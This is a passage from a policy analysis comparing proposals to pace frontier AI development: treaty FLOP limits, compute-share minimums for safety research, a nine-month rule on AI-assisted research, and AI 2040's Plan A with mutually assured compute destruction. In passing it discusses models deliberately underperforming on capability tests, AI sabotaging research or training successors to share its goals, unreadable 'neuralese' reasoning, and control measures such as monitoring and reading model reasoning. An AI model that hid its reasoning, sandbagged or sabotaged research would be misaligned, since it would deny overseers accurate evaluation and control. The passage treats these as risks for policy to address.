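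Suppose researchers discovered a method that halved the compute needed for training. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP that day, but either country could restore the old limit a month later by refusing to approve the change. The need for consensus makes the limits hard to raise, and MIRI presents it as a protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. But a deadlock over lowering the limits would favour whichever country wanted more capable AI.

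*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same FLOP limits but gave neither country a veto. It put a council of 15 countries in charge, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and let the council change the limits by majority vote. Its research rules were broader, covering any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models and all research on AI beyond machine learning. The later version narrowed those rules and left most of the checking to the United States and China, which already have large intelligence services.

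### The six stages

Appendix C of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how the two countries might reach such a deal. MIRI calls it a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend it as a plan.

1. The leaders of the United States and China promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both start tracking chips and AI research, publish limited figures, and begin work on ways to verify a future agreement.
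2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. Once a year, each country confidentially tells the other about its most consequential AI systems, including what they can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. The countries keep weights and algorithms secret, but give notice before major training runs. Other countries start to share information voluntarily.
3. The two countries negotiate the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, along with the rules on chips and research. They test the methods for checking how chips are used.
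4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time they have gained to work on the safety of superintelligence, and on problems such as misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. They adapt the agreement as circumstances change.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The first three stages build trust without reducing anything, and the whole cut comes in the fourth. Developers who had trained models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then face a limit 500 times lower. Governments could instead set the first limit at 10^26 FLOP and lower it to 10^25 and then 10^24, checking compliance each time. Inspectors would gain practice while mistakes mattered less.

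MIRI has reason to prefer a single drop, because developers could still train very large models under the looser early limits, and nobody knows which model would turn out to be dangerous. Governments can lower the limit later, but that won't remove a dangerous model that somebody has already trained and copied. MIRI's own scenario has the same problem, because nothing in its first three stages stops developers from training larger models while diplomats negotiate.

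### The cost to safety research

MIRI wants the agreement to give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It expects this may take decades and would keep the limits until researchers had a long record of success. A critic in the online discussion objected that researchers also need money, talented colleagues, compute for experiments, and capable models to use as assistants and test subjects. The critic would rather work out which models people can safely control and then do alignment research with the most capable of them.

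How much this matters depends on how long the agreement would last. The critic had taken part in several war games of similar agreements and reported that the agreements often broke down. If the agreement held for thirty years, researchers might make up for weaker models by taking more time. If it collapsed after five, they would have missed years of work with stronger models and would face a renewed race without the results of that work.

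MIRI replies mainly to the idea that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. It concedes that this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but calls it "an irresponsible gamble". Systems that had just reached human level might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to share the researchers' goals already, or do useful work despite having other goals. MIRI thinks both are unlikely and doubts that anyone could justifiably be confident of either.

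This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects AI to solve alignment quickly, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method still works on larger models has to try it on them, whether or not they are useful as assistants. Existing models would meet part of this need, but the researcher could use at most 10^23 FLOP to retrain one, which is a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

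Another participant in the discussion suggested that a safety team in this position could ask the international body for more compute. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other work that the Director-General considers safe. But either the United States or China could veto an exception, and each might suspect that the other's safety experiment was really an attempt to build a better model.

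## Third design: keep the chips and cut the share used for capability research

MIRI's draft would limit each training run. Other proposals would limit the total compute a developer can use for capability research, leaving the rest of its chips for customers and safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out several such rules. The United States could impose them on its own developers without waiting for China, though the project hopes they would lead to an international agreement.

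### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The project was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading American AI companies published in July 2026. More than 1,000 people signed within days, and the number later passed 1,300. They feared that once AI systems do most AI research, capabilities could rise faster than anyone can understand or control. In the text that *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

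The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they disagree about how much to slow down. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes two of them. Dean Ball expects a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of support for any particular cut.

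Fortune (2026) suggests that the vague wording may reflect the political climate. Anthropic had just suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The simplest rule on the AI Futures Project's list would temporarily require developers to use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers (external inference) and to leave the rest idle. They would keep earning revenue but could not train new frontier models. The project regards this as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

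Under the longer-lasting rule, a developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. With 1 million H100-equivalents, that would be at least 700,000 for customers, at least 250,000 for safety and at most 50,000 for capability research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. If that developer had 1 million H100-equivalents, it would keep every chip, but the rule would cut its capability research compute by 92 percent, from 640,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. The developer would also need customers for almost four times as much inference as before, and might have to lower its prices to find them.

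At 40 percent of their rated speed, the remaining 50,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than xAI used to train Grok 4. They would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. A developer could still build a very large model by using its whole allowance for one training run, but it would have no compute left for experiments.

The allowance also grows with the fleet. At the growth rate AI 2027 projected, a 5 percent share would reach 170,000 H100-equivalents after a year, and the government would have to lower it to about 1.5 percent to keep capability research at 50,000.

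### Tightening the shares in steps

The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capability of every frontier model, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums as capability rises. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The government would add private tests to make the score harder to manipulate. A developer might still deliberately train its models to do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the developer's records for signs that it trained them to do badly.

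The project suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raising it to 25 percent as the arrangements are shown to work. It gives no full schedule, so the one below, for a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, fills the gaps with invented figures.

| Step | External inference, at least | Published safety research, at least | Capability research, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 500,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
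| First capability threshold | 600,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Second capability threshold | 700,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Temporary stop | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Auditors would have to keep checking after each step, since a developer could reverse any of them within days.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the percentages. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit now to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time AI reaches 205 points, and to raise that share as capability increases. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top human experts at about 210. On ptd's rough assumption that danger doubles every 5 points, the 25% share would take effect only one doubling before that level. ptd admits that this is not enough but defends it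 as a precedent that companies might accept.

The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing earlier, at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some would clearly prefer to start today, while others think that would be neutral or only slightly good. They all support trials now, especially of a safety minimum between 5 and 20 percent.

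### Publication in place of judgement

To enforce a safety minimum directly, a regulator would have to decide which research counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because companies know far more about their work than a regulator does, and most projects probably advance both safety and capability. It proposes instead that auditors check that the developer publishes the code and results of everything it runs on its safety compute. A developer that used those chips to find a better training method would then have to share it with competitors who hadn't helped fund the research.

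This removes most of the reason to cheat, but published work can still advance capability across the whole industry. In its modelling, the project allows for this by assuming that the 25 percent used for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent used directly for capability research. In the example, the developer would effectively be using 100,000 chips for capability research, twice its nominal allowance.

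Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A developer that did not want to reveal its best algorithms might leave them out of its published experiments, and the results might then not apply to its most advanced models. The project would therefore let developers withhold code that reveals a model's design if auditors approved the exception in advance, and researchers could ask to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and require publication of any progress in capability. They would have to recognise such progress, which requires some of the judgement that the project was meant to avoid.

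That is one reason to start at 5 percent. If developers spent all of it on capability research, the damage would be small, and the government could change the rules before raising the minimum. The project also considers letting developers keep their safety research secret a competitive option. Auditors would estimate how much each developer would gain by applying the results to its main models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly.

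### Allowing only older models to assist AI research

The AI Futures Project also describes a rule under which developers could use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would not restrict how developers divide their compute. The project recommends choosing either this rule or the compute minimums, though a government could combine the rule with a minimum for safety research.

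Suppose a model finishes training in January 2027 and is allowed to assist research from October. If it helps build a successor that finishes training in March 2028, the successor could not assist until December 2028. Each improvement in AI's ability to do research would therefore take at least nine months to contribute to the next one.

The delay matters little while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as the newest one. It matters much more if AI research starts to accelerate. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect the delay to matter little.

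The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before developers could use them for AI research. At present, according to Fist and Khan, companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

One reader of the proposal objected on the AI Futures Project's website that capability could build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behave as intended, and that it would be hard to say when training ends. Public release would partly answer the first objection, but ordinary customer use would not show how a model behaves when it is helping to build another model. The second may be more serious, because developers keep training models after release. If every update restarted the nine months, a developer would have a reason not to correct a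 safety problem, but if updates did not count, it could keep improving an old model and use the improved version immediately.

Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if developers exploited them.

### How much time the rules might gain

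The AI Futures Project modelled the 70 and 25 percent minimums as taking effect when developers reach Automated Coder. It used two sets of assumptions about AI progress, the median estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo and those of his colleague Eli Lifland. In the results, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels.

Larsen and Dean later suggested a simpler rule. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and the share used for capability research would then be capped. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable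 agreement in place, and they mention both *AI 2040*'s plan and MIRI's.

The AI Futures Project expects American action alone to produce a delay of at most about a year, because it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

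More safety research might reduce the risk even without a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability to 51 percent while capability advances on its original schedule. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

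If this is right, nearly all the benefit would come from a safety minimum rather than from the cut in capability research. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model excludes long delays by assumption. The model also depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. Its results are a reason to consider carefully where the safety compute comes from, but they do little to show that a longer delay would be useless.

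### A cap, a tax and a limit on single runs

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines three limits. An annual cap would limit the compute each company could use for research and development. Below that cap, companies would pay a progressive tax on this compute, with a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap would limit any single training run.

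Suppose the annual cap is equivalent to running 100,000 H100s all year, and the tax starts at 50,000. A company that uses 40,000 pays no tax, while one that uses 90,000 pays tax on the last 40,000, at rates that rise as it approaches the cap. No company may exceed the cap, even by paying more. These limits are absolute amounts, so a company cannot raise them by buying more chips, as it could if they were a fixed percentage of its compute.

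The essay proposes both a cap and a tax because different harms call for different limits. It uses the cap for dangers that appear suddenly at some level of capability, such as losing control of a system, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. The tax lets the most valuable research continue while discouraging the rest. It also reduces the overhang, since companies will pay more for compute as research becomes more productive. But this also means the tax slows research less each year unless the government raises it.

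The limit on single runs is meant to stop a company from saving up its research budget for one enormous model. It also gives some protection against false accounting, because one large run would be harder to disguise than thousands of experiments. The author would let companies earn a higher research cap by presenting an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress. That would give them a commercial reason to do safety research without requiring them to spend a set share of compute on it.

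A company could try to escape the cap by splitting itself into several companies, so the government would have to add up the compute of related firms. A cap on each company would also affect only the leaders at first. Smaller rivals would catch up, and more companies might then be able to build dangerous systems.

The author objects to a six-month pause because the resulting overhang would let developers catch up quickly afterwards. Time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems similar to the ones they worry about. A slowdown therefore has to last through that period, and governments should be able to adjust it as they learn where the danger lies.

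### The Institute for Progress and conditional reallocation

The Institute for Progress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, write guidelines rather than set a percentage in advance. The guidelines would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would consider incentives to move its resources to safer uses, including defences against AI misuse.

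The institute does not think that automated research justifies such a shift today. It finds empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but less support for the other two claims behind the letter, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response. Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

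Fist and colleagues are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. They still recommend preparing, because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures such as a ban on new data centres. They want any policy to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. The AI Futures Project's minimums would meet the second condition by sending more compute to customers, but would probably fail the first because they restrict all capability research, regardless of how dangerous it is.

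The two camps could agree on thresholds, since someone who expects automated research to remain safe could accept a rule that applies only if it becomes dangerous. But the institute itself warns that acceleration could come quickly and with little notice. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if a rule waits for the Automated Coder milestone, developers might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached that one.

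### Legal authority and access for auditors

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader who knows the legislative process in detail disagreed in the discussion of the proposal. No existing statute explicitly covers the allocation of compute, and the most obvious candidate, the Defense Production Act, exists to make factories produce more. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, and the project expects Automated Coder long before then.

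Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government had already made Anthropic and OpenAI hold back models. The Anthropic case supports this point only weakly, because it involved existing export controls. A rule about how a company uses its own chips domestically would need a different legal basis.

Access for auditors raises a similar problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent. One commenter warned that a company could withdraw its consent once an audit threatened to restrict training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access without the bank's consent.

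### Ways around a limit on research

A developer could evade the minimums by calling capability research something else. For example, it could pay an outside company to generate training data with the developer's models, count the work as external inference, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Customers could still use external inference for their own AI research, so some capability research might move to companies outside the rule.

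In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that withstands this kind of relabelling. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss useful capability research, and they exclude work that needs little compute. If auditors could not agree on what counts as narrow safety work, Westover and Sheffield suggest counting it as capability research too. That would be easier to enforce, but safety teams would then compete with capability teams for the same small compute allowance.

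A smaller allowance requires more accurate audits. In the fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that ordinary company logs would be too unreliable, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 for capability research, more than the 50,000 it could legally use under the AI Futures Project's rule. Under a 20 percent cap, the same error would increase its capability research compute by less than a third. A very low cap might therefore require better technical checks than governments have now.

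The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even a total stop would leave gaps. A developer that saw the stop coming could use its models to generate large amounts of training data beforehand, for use when training resumed. This would create an overhang of data in addition to any overhang of chips. Imposing the stop suddenly would leave less time for such preparation, but also less time to set up audits.

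The other gap is that engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute. A developer that doubled the efficiency of inference could serve the same customers with half the chips, or let its models reason for longer on each question, which would make them more useful without further training. Some of these improvements would also reduce the compute needed for research after the stop, because AI agents doing experiments run on inference. It is less clear how far people could improve training methods without large experiments. The June essay notes that training models to reason step by step would not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, so researchers could not have discovered its value with small experiments alone.

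### Most of the extra time comes too early

Even if every developer complied, a constant share would time the delay poorly. According to the AI Futures Project's analysis, most of the additional time comes while capability is relatively low. The project would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research and government. Most of the delay probably comes early because better AI researchers get more out of the same compute, so a 5 percent share that slows research severely at first slows it less as the models improve.

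Lowering the share as capability rises would move some of the delay to the later period. Developers would then face the strictest limits when each additional chip was most valuable to them and when a small amount of hidden research would help a cheater most. The nine-month rule distributes the delay better, but it requires harder decisions about what counts as AI research.

For these reasons the AI Futures Project would eventually replace fixed shares with a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. Independent assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk. A developer could then use more compute for capability research when it had good evidence of safety, but would otherwise have to slow down. It could also lower its estimated risk by choosing safer methods, even if they needed ten times as much compute. The project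 admits that nobody has yet shown that assessors can estimate this risk reliably, that companies would press them for favourable estimates, and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute share is a cruder limit, but breaches are much easier to prove.

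## Fourth design: keep the compute and give up riskier methods

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, argues against cutting the total supply of compute. Its main argument is that a developer can switch to a safer method that needs ten times as much compute only if it has that much. The plan would delay superintelligence by about ten years, but it would hold back algorithms and let the stock of chips grow. Developers would use the extra compute for methods that are less efficient but easier to keep safe.

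The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as authors. Greenblatt, who proposed the first design, thus also co-wrote the fourth. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen now expects the development of superintelligence to take a single year and wants it to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

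### Why the authors want some progress

In the scenario, the two governments take joint control of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models there, under the rising ceiling on capability described earlier. Once the ceiling stops rising, the governments set huge numbers of these models to work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the models might not share human goals, so their safety depends mainly on control. Guards protect the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people read the models' reasoning. The scenario reaches superintelligence around 2040, once researchers are confident they have solved alignment.

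Scott Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Agreements collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years. A country that had hidden some chips would have longer to use them. Better hardware and algorithms might eventually let a university cluster train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every cluster of that size. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that AI might help prevent.

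One of the plan's authors goes further and argues that five well-used years could reduce the risk more than ten years of waiting. Alignment might require hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, and only AI could do that much work in a decade. Waiting could also leave researchers studying the wrong kind of AI. If governments had imposed a long pause before the transformer was invented, safety researchers would have spent it on networks that few people use today.

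A critic in the online discussion doubted that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts could work for years without somebody losing control of them. A member of the team replied that both governments would monitor AI research on legal chips, and that an illegal project would have far less compute. The reply addresses the risk of a secret project better than it addresses the critic's main worry, that no amount of regulation would contain so many capable systems. Anyone who shares that worry has little reason to want the extra compute.

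### The safety tax

One example of a safety tax is a ban on reasoning that humans cannot read. A model could pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing a readable chain of thought. Each list can carry much more information than a word, but humans can't follow it. AI researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, many researchers agree that readable reasoning helps safety and would be sorry to lose it. But each company has a reason to investigate neuralese, because it expects a competitor to. If every company had to give up neuralese, none would fall behind the others, and all could use more compute to recover the lost performance.

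Suppose readable reasoning needs 10 times as much compute as neuralese to get the same result (an invented figure). If neuralese has an algorithmic efficiency of 1 in the identity from the start of this report, readable reasoning has an efficiency of 0.1.

| Physical compute | Method | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neuralese | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | Readable reasoning | 0.1 | 10 |
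| 1,000 | Readable reasoning | 0.1 | 100 |
| 50 | Readable reasoning | 0.1 | 5 |

A developer with 100 units of compute that gives up neuralese loses 90 percent of its effective compute and needs 1,000 units to get it back. If an agreement also made it destroy half its chips, its effective compute would be 5. The paper therefore treats a cut in compute as bad for safety, because a developer with fewer chips can give up less efficiency and still reach a given level of capability.

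Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, critiques the plan in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The critique takes the plan's growth rates from another supplement. The world's compute would multiply by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033, and then by about 1.6 a year for most of the time until 2040. This growth would let developers offset a tenfold safety tax in about 17 months at the first rate and in five years at the second.

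Developers could use each increase in compute only once, either to make up for a banned method or to make models more capable. Compute would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040. If developers gave up two methods and each ban multiplied the compute they needed by 10, the bans would use up a factor of 100 and leave a factor of 100 for greater capability. The bans may also increase the compute needed each time someone uses a model. A model that needs 10 times as much compute to answer a question can serve only a tenth as many people on the same chips.

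A country that had reduced its stock of chips could ban neuralese too. Its models would be weaker, which may itself make them safer. The safety tax is therefore an argument for more compute only if the world needs very capable models within a decade or so. The authors think it does, because they want AI to do most of the alignment research. MIRI considers that a gamble and would accept weaker models and wait.

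### Chips can be guarded, but ideas leak

If the world needs more capable models, developers could get them through better algorithms or more chips. The fourth design would use more chips, because governments can count and guard them, whereas a researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it to a covert project. That project would then benefit from research meant to help only the monitored developers.

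The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares three ways of handling this.

- Under total research transparency, the public could see almost all code, experiments and AI reasoning from the monitored research centres. Only the weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret. Anyone could buy compute there and run experiments on partly trained models.
- Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secured area with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would release reports, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Researchers could still go home, and would carry much of what they knew with them.
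- Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would live inside the secured area and could not communicate with anyone outside. Everybody else would have to trust the auditors.

The first column of figures below comes from the supplement, which calls its estimates very rough and invites security experts to improve on them. One of the plan's authors supplied the other columns.

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information reaching the public |
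|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The total averages the two columns before it, because the author assumes half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. With total transparency, for example, half of 67 plus half of 10 is about 38. If compute accounted for 80 percent of progress instead, only about 21 percent of the total would leak, which is the numerical case for getting progress from chips.

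The paper recommends total transparency, even though it leaks the most, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. At present, the only outside experts a regulator could consult about the newest models work for the companies it is trying to regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check each safety argument, and a company that broke the rules would have to deceive all of them. Publication would also weaken the motive to develop neuralese, since competitors could copy it immediately. Under filtered transparency, a company that found a way to use neuralese could keep the advantage, so it would have an incentive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

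Weights would be easier to protect because they are so large. The supplement proposes limiting all outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second. Users would bid for shares of the connection, and the public would get a copy of whatever they sent. At that speed, a model with 10 trillion weights of one byte each would take almost four months to copy, even if a thief had the whole connection. Alexander expects the theft to take decades, which would require a much larger model or a thief limited to a small part of the connection.

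The authors acknowledge that openness has drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, and would have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use, so the authors suggest subsidies. They also expect opposition from the leading companies and much of the US government, which would not want to give China the algorithms.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted nearly the reverse, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to such restrictions if governments found the political will. Another participant argued that mutual inspection would undermine secrecy, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both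 governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and each could then run it in secret.

### Dry tinder

The growing stock of chips would be an overhang, which the paper calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the race to superintelligence might be more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. Forethought calculates from this that 100 times as much compute would make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and 10,000 times as much would make it about 625 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

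| Year the agreement fails | Compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion (2030 = 1) | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't shorten every step, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result. An AI would have to find ways around almost every such delay to fit a year's progress into a day, and it would have no time to test them. The figure for 2040 is therefore hard to believe, but the danger doesn't depend on it. Even if the explosion became only 5 times as fast, a year's progress would take about ten weeks, leaving governments little time to negotiate a new agreement.

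Companies could study new methods as long as they published them, and governments would then ban the use of any they judged too dangerous. Publication would add to the danger, because everyone would know the banned methods and a country that left the agreement could start using them at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion of their own. Each might fear that another was about to do so and be tempted to act first.

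How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the plan could remove that shortage and cause the event it was supposed to prevent.

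### Destruction prepared in advance

The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because the other could still destroy it in return. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the aim as making progress reversible.

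1. Each country puts some chips into an agreed reserve, which the authors call cold storage. The reserves reflect the balance of power before the agreement. In Forethought's account, the United States holds 80 percent of them, China 8 percent and the rest of the world 12 percent.
2. The countries build their new data centres where their rival can reach them. American ones go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones go to Canada, next to the United States.
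3. The new chips work only while they receive encrypted messages from the rival telling them to continue. American chips need messages from China, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States.
4. If the agreement fails, each country destroys its own data centres as it leaves, so that the rival cannot seize them. If a country tries to keep its chips, the rival stops the messages and attacks the buildings.
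5. Both countries return to their reserves.

The sites are near the rival because a country that could defend its data centres might try to keep them, start a war over them, or decide that destroying the other side's was too much trouble. The United States would have no realistic hope of holding off China in Mongolia, so it would lose little by destroying chips it could not keep, and ideally nobody would fire a missile.

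This is also a reduction in compute, but the countries would prepare it in advance and carry it out only if the agreement broke down. Suppose the reserves equal the world's entire 2030 stock of 100 units. By 2040 the world would have 1,000,000 units. Forethought reports that, in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of compute that year and China has 20 percent.

| Holder | 2040, before destruction | Reserve, after destruction |
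|---|---|---|
| United States | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 200,000 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | 450,000 | 12 |

Each country would lose more than 99.9 percent of its compute, far more than in the first stage of any plan to destroy chips gradually. The countries would also have to make this cut in a crisis, after they had stopped cooperating, whereas a staged reduction can stop at the last level that both sides have confirmed. Even after the chips were destroyed, everyone would still know the algorithms published since 2030, so the race would restart from a more dangerous position than the one the countries had left.

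One author suggests adding useful things to the reserves over the years, such as the weights of models with a large safety tax, and chips with such a model built permanently into the hardware. A country that lost its data centres would then still have safe AI to use.

### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Each side would first have to notice that the other was cheating. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion could take two weeks, detecting the cheating within a few days might be too slow, because the cheater could copy its new weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. One critic of the plan adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can clearly see incoming missiles on radar. Experts might disagree about whether the evidence showed a forbidden AI project.

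The rival would then have to act quickly. Forethought warns that the cheater might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and flown in troops to defend the buildings. It suggests banning each country's armed forces from the region around its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, it might have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European project.

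Forethought is most concerned that the rival would choose not to act. If the United States broke the AI agreement, the fear of losing its own data centres in return would discourage China from destroying American ones, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. In the example above, the United States has less than twice as much compute as China before the destruction and ten times as much afterwards.

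The losses would extend beyond data centres. A country that still had its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and one that had billions of robots could soon replace the factories. The plan therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. Forethought thinks these would make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. A government would have to give them up because of a danger that many of its citizens might doubt. Forethought notes that NVIDIA successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater resistance to destroying factories and robots on this scale.

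Forethought suggests, as a possible remedy, programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. It would also require people to trust AI with that decision before the alignment research was finished.

The threat could also serve purposes unrelated to AI safety. The critic who made the comparison with radar imagines that China might come to depend less on AI chips than the United States does. China could then gain by provoking the destruction of everyone's chips. An unstable leader on either side could cause the same result for no good reason. Friedman complains in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient geography, although both are sovereign countries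 that would bargain over their role. Friedman adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a situation stable.

These objections apply most strongly to a country that cheats while pretending to comply. The arrangement looks more workable if both governments openly agree that the deal is over, because each can then watch the other switch off its chips. But governments that could cooperate that well might not need the threat.

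### Growing through algorithms instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. This resembles "Plan A*", the variant that would restrict the supply of chips. Much less compute would be available to fuel a rapid rise in capability, so governments could pause more easily and a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous.

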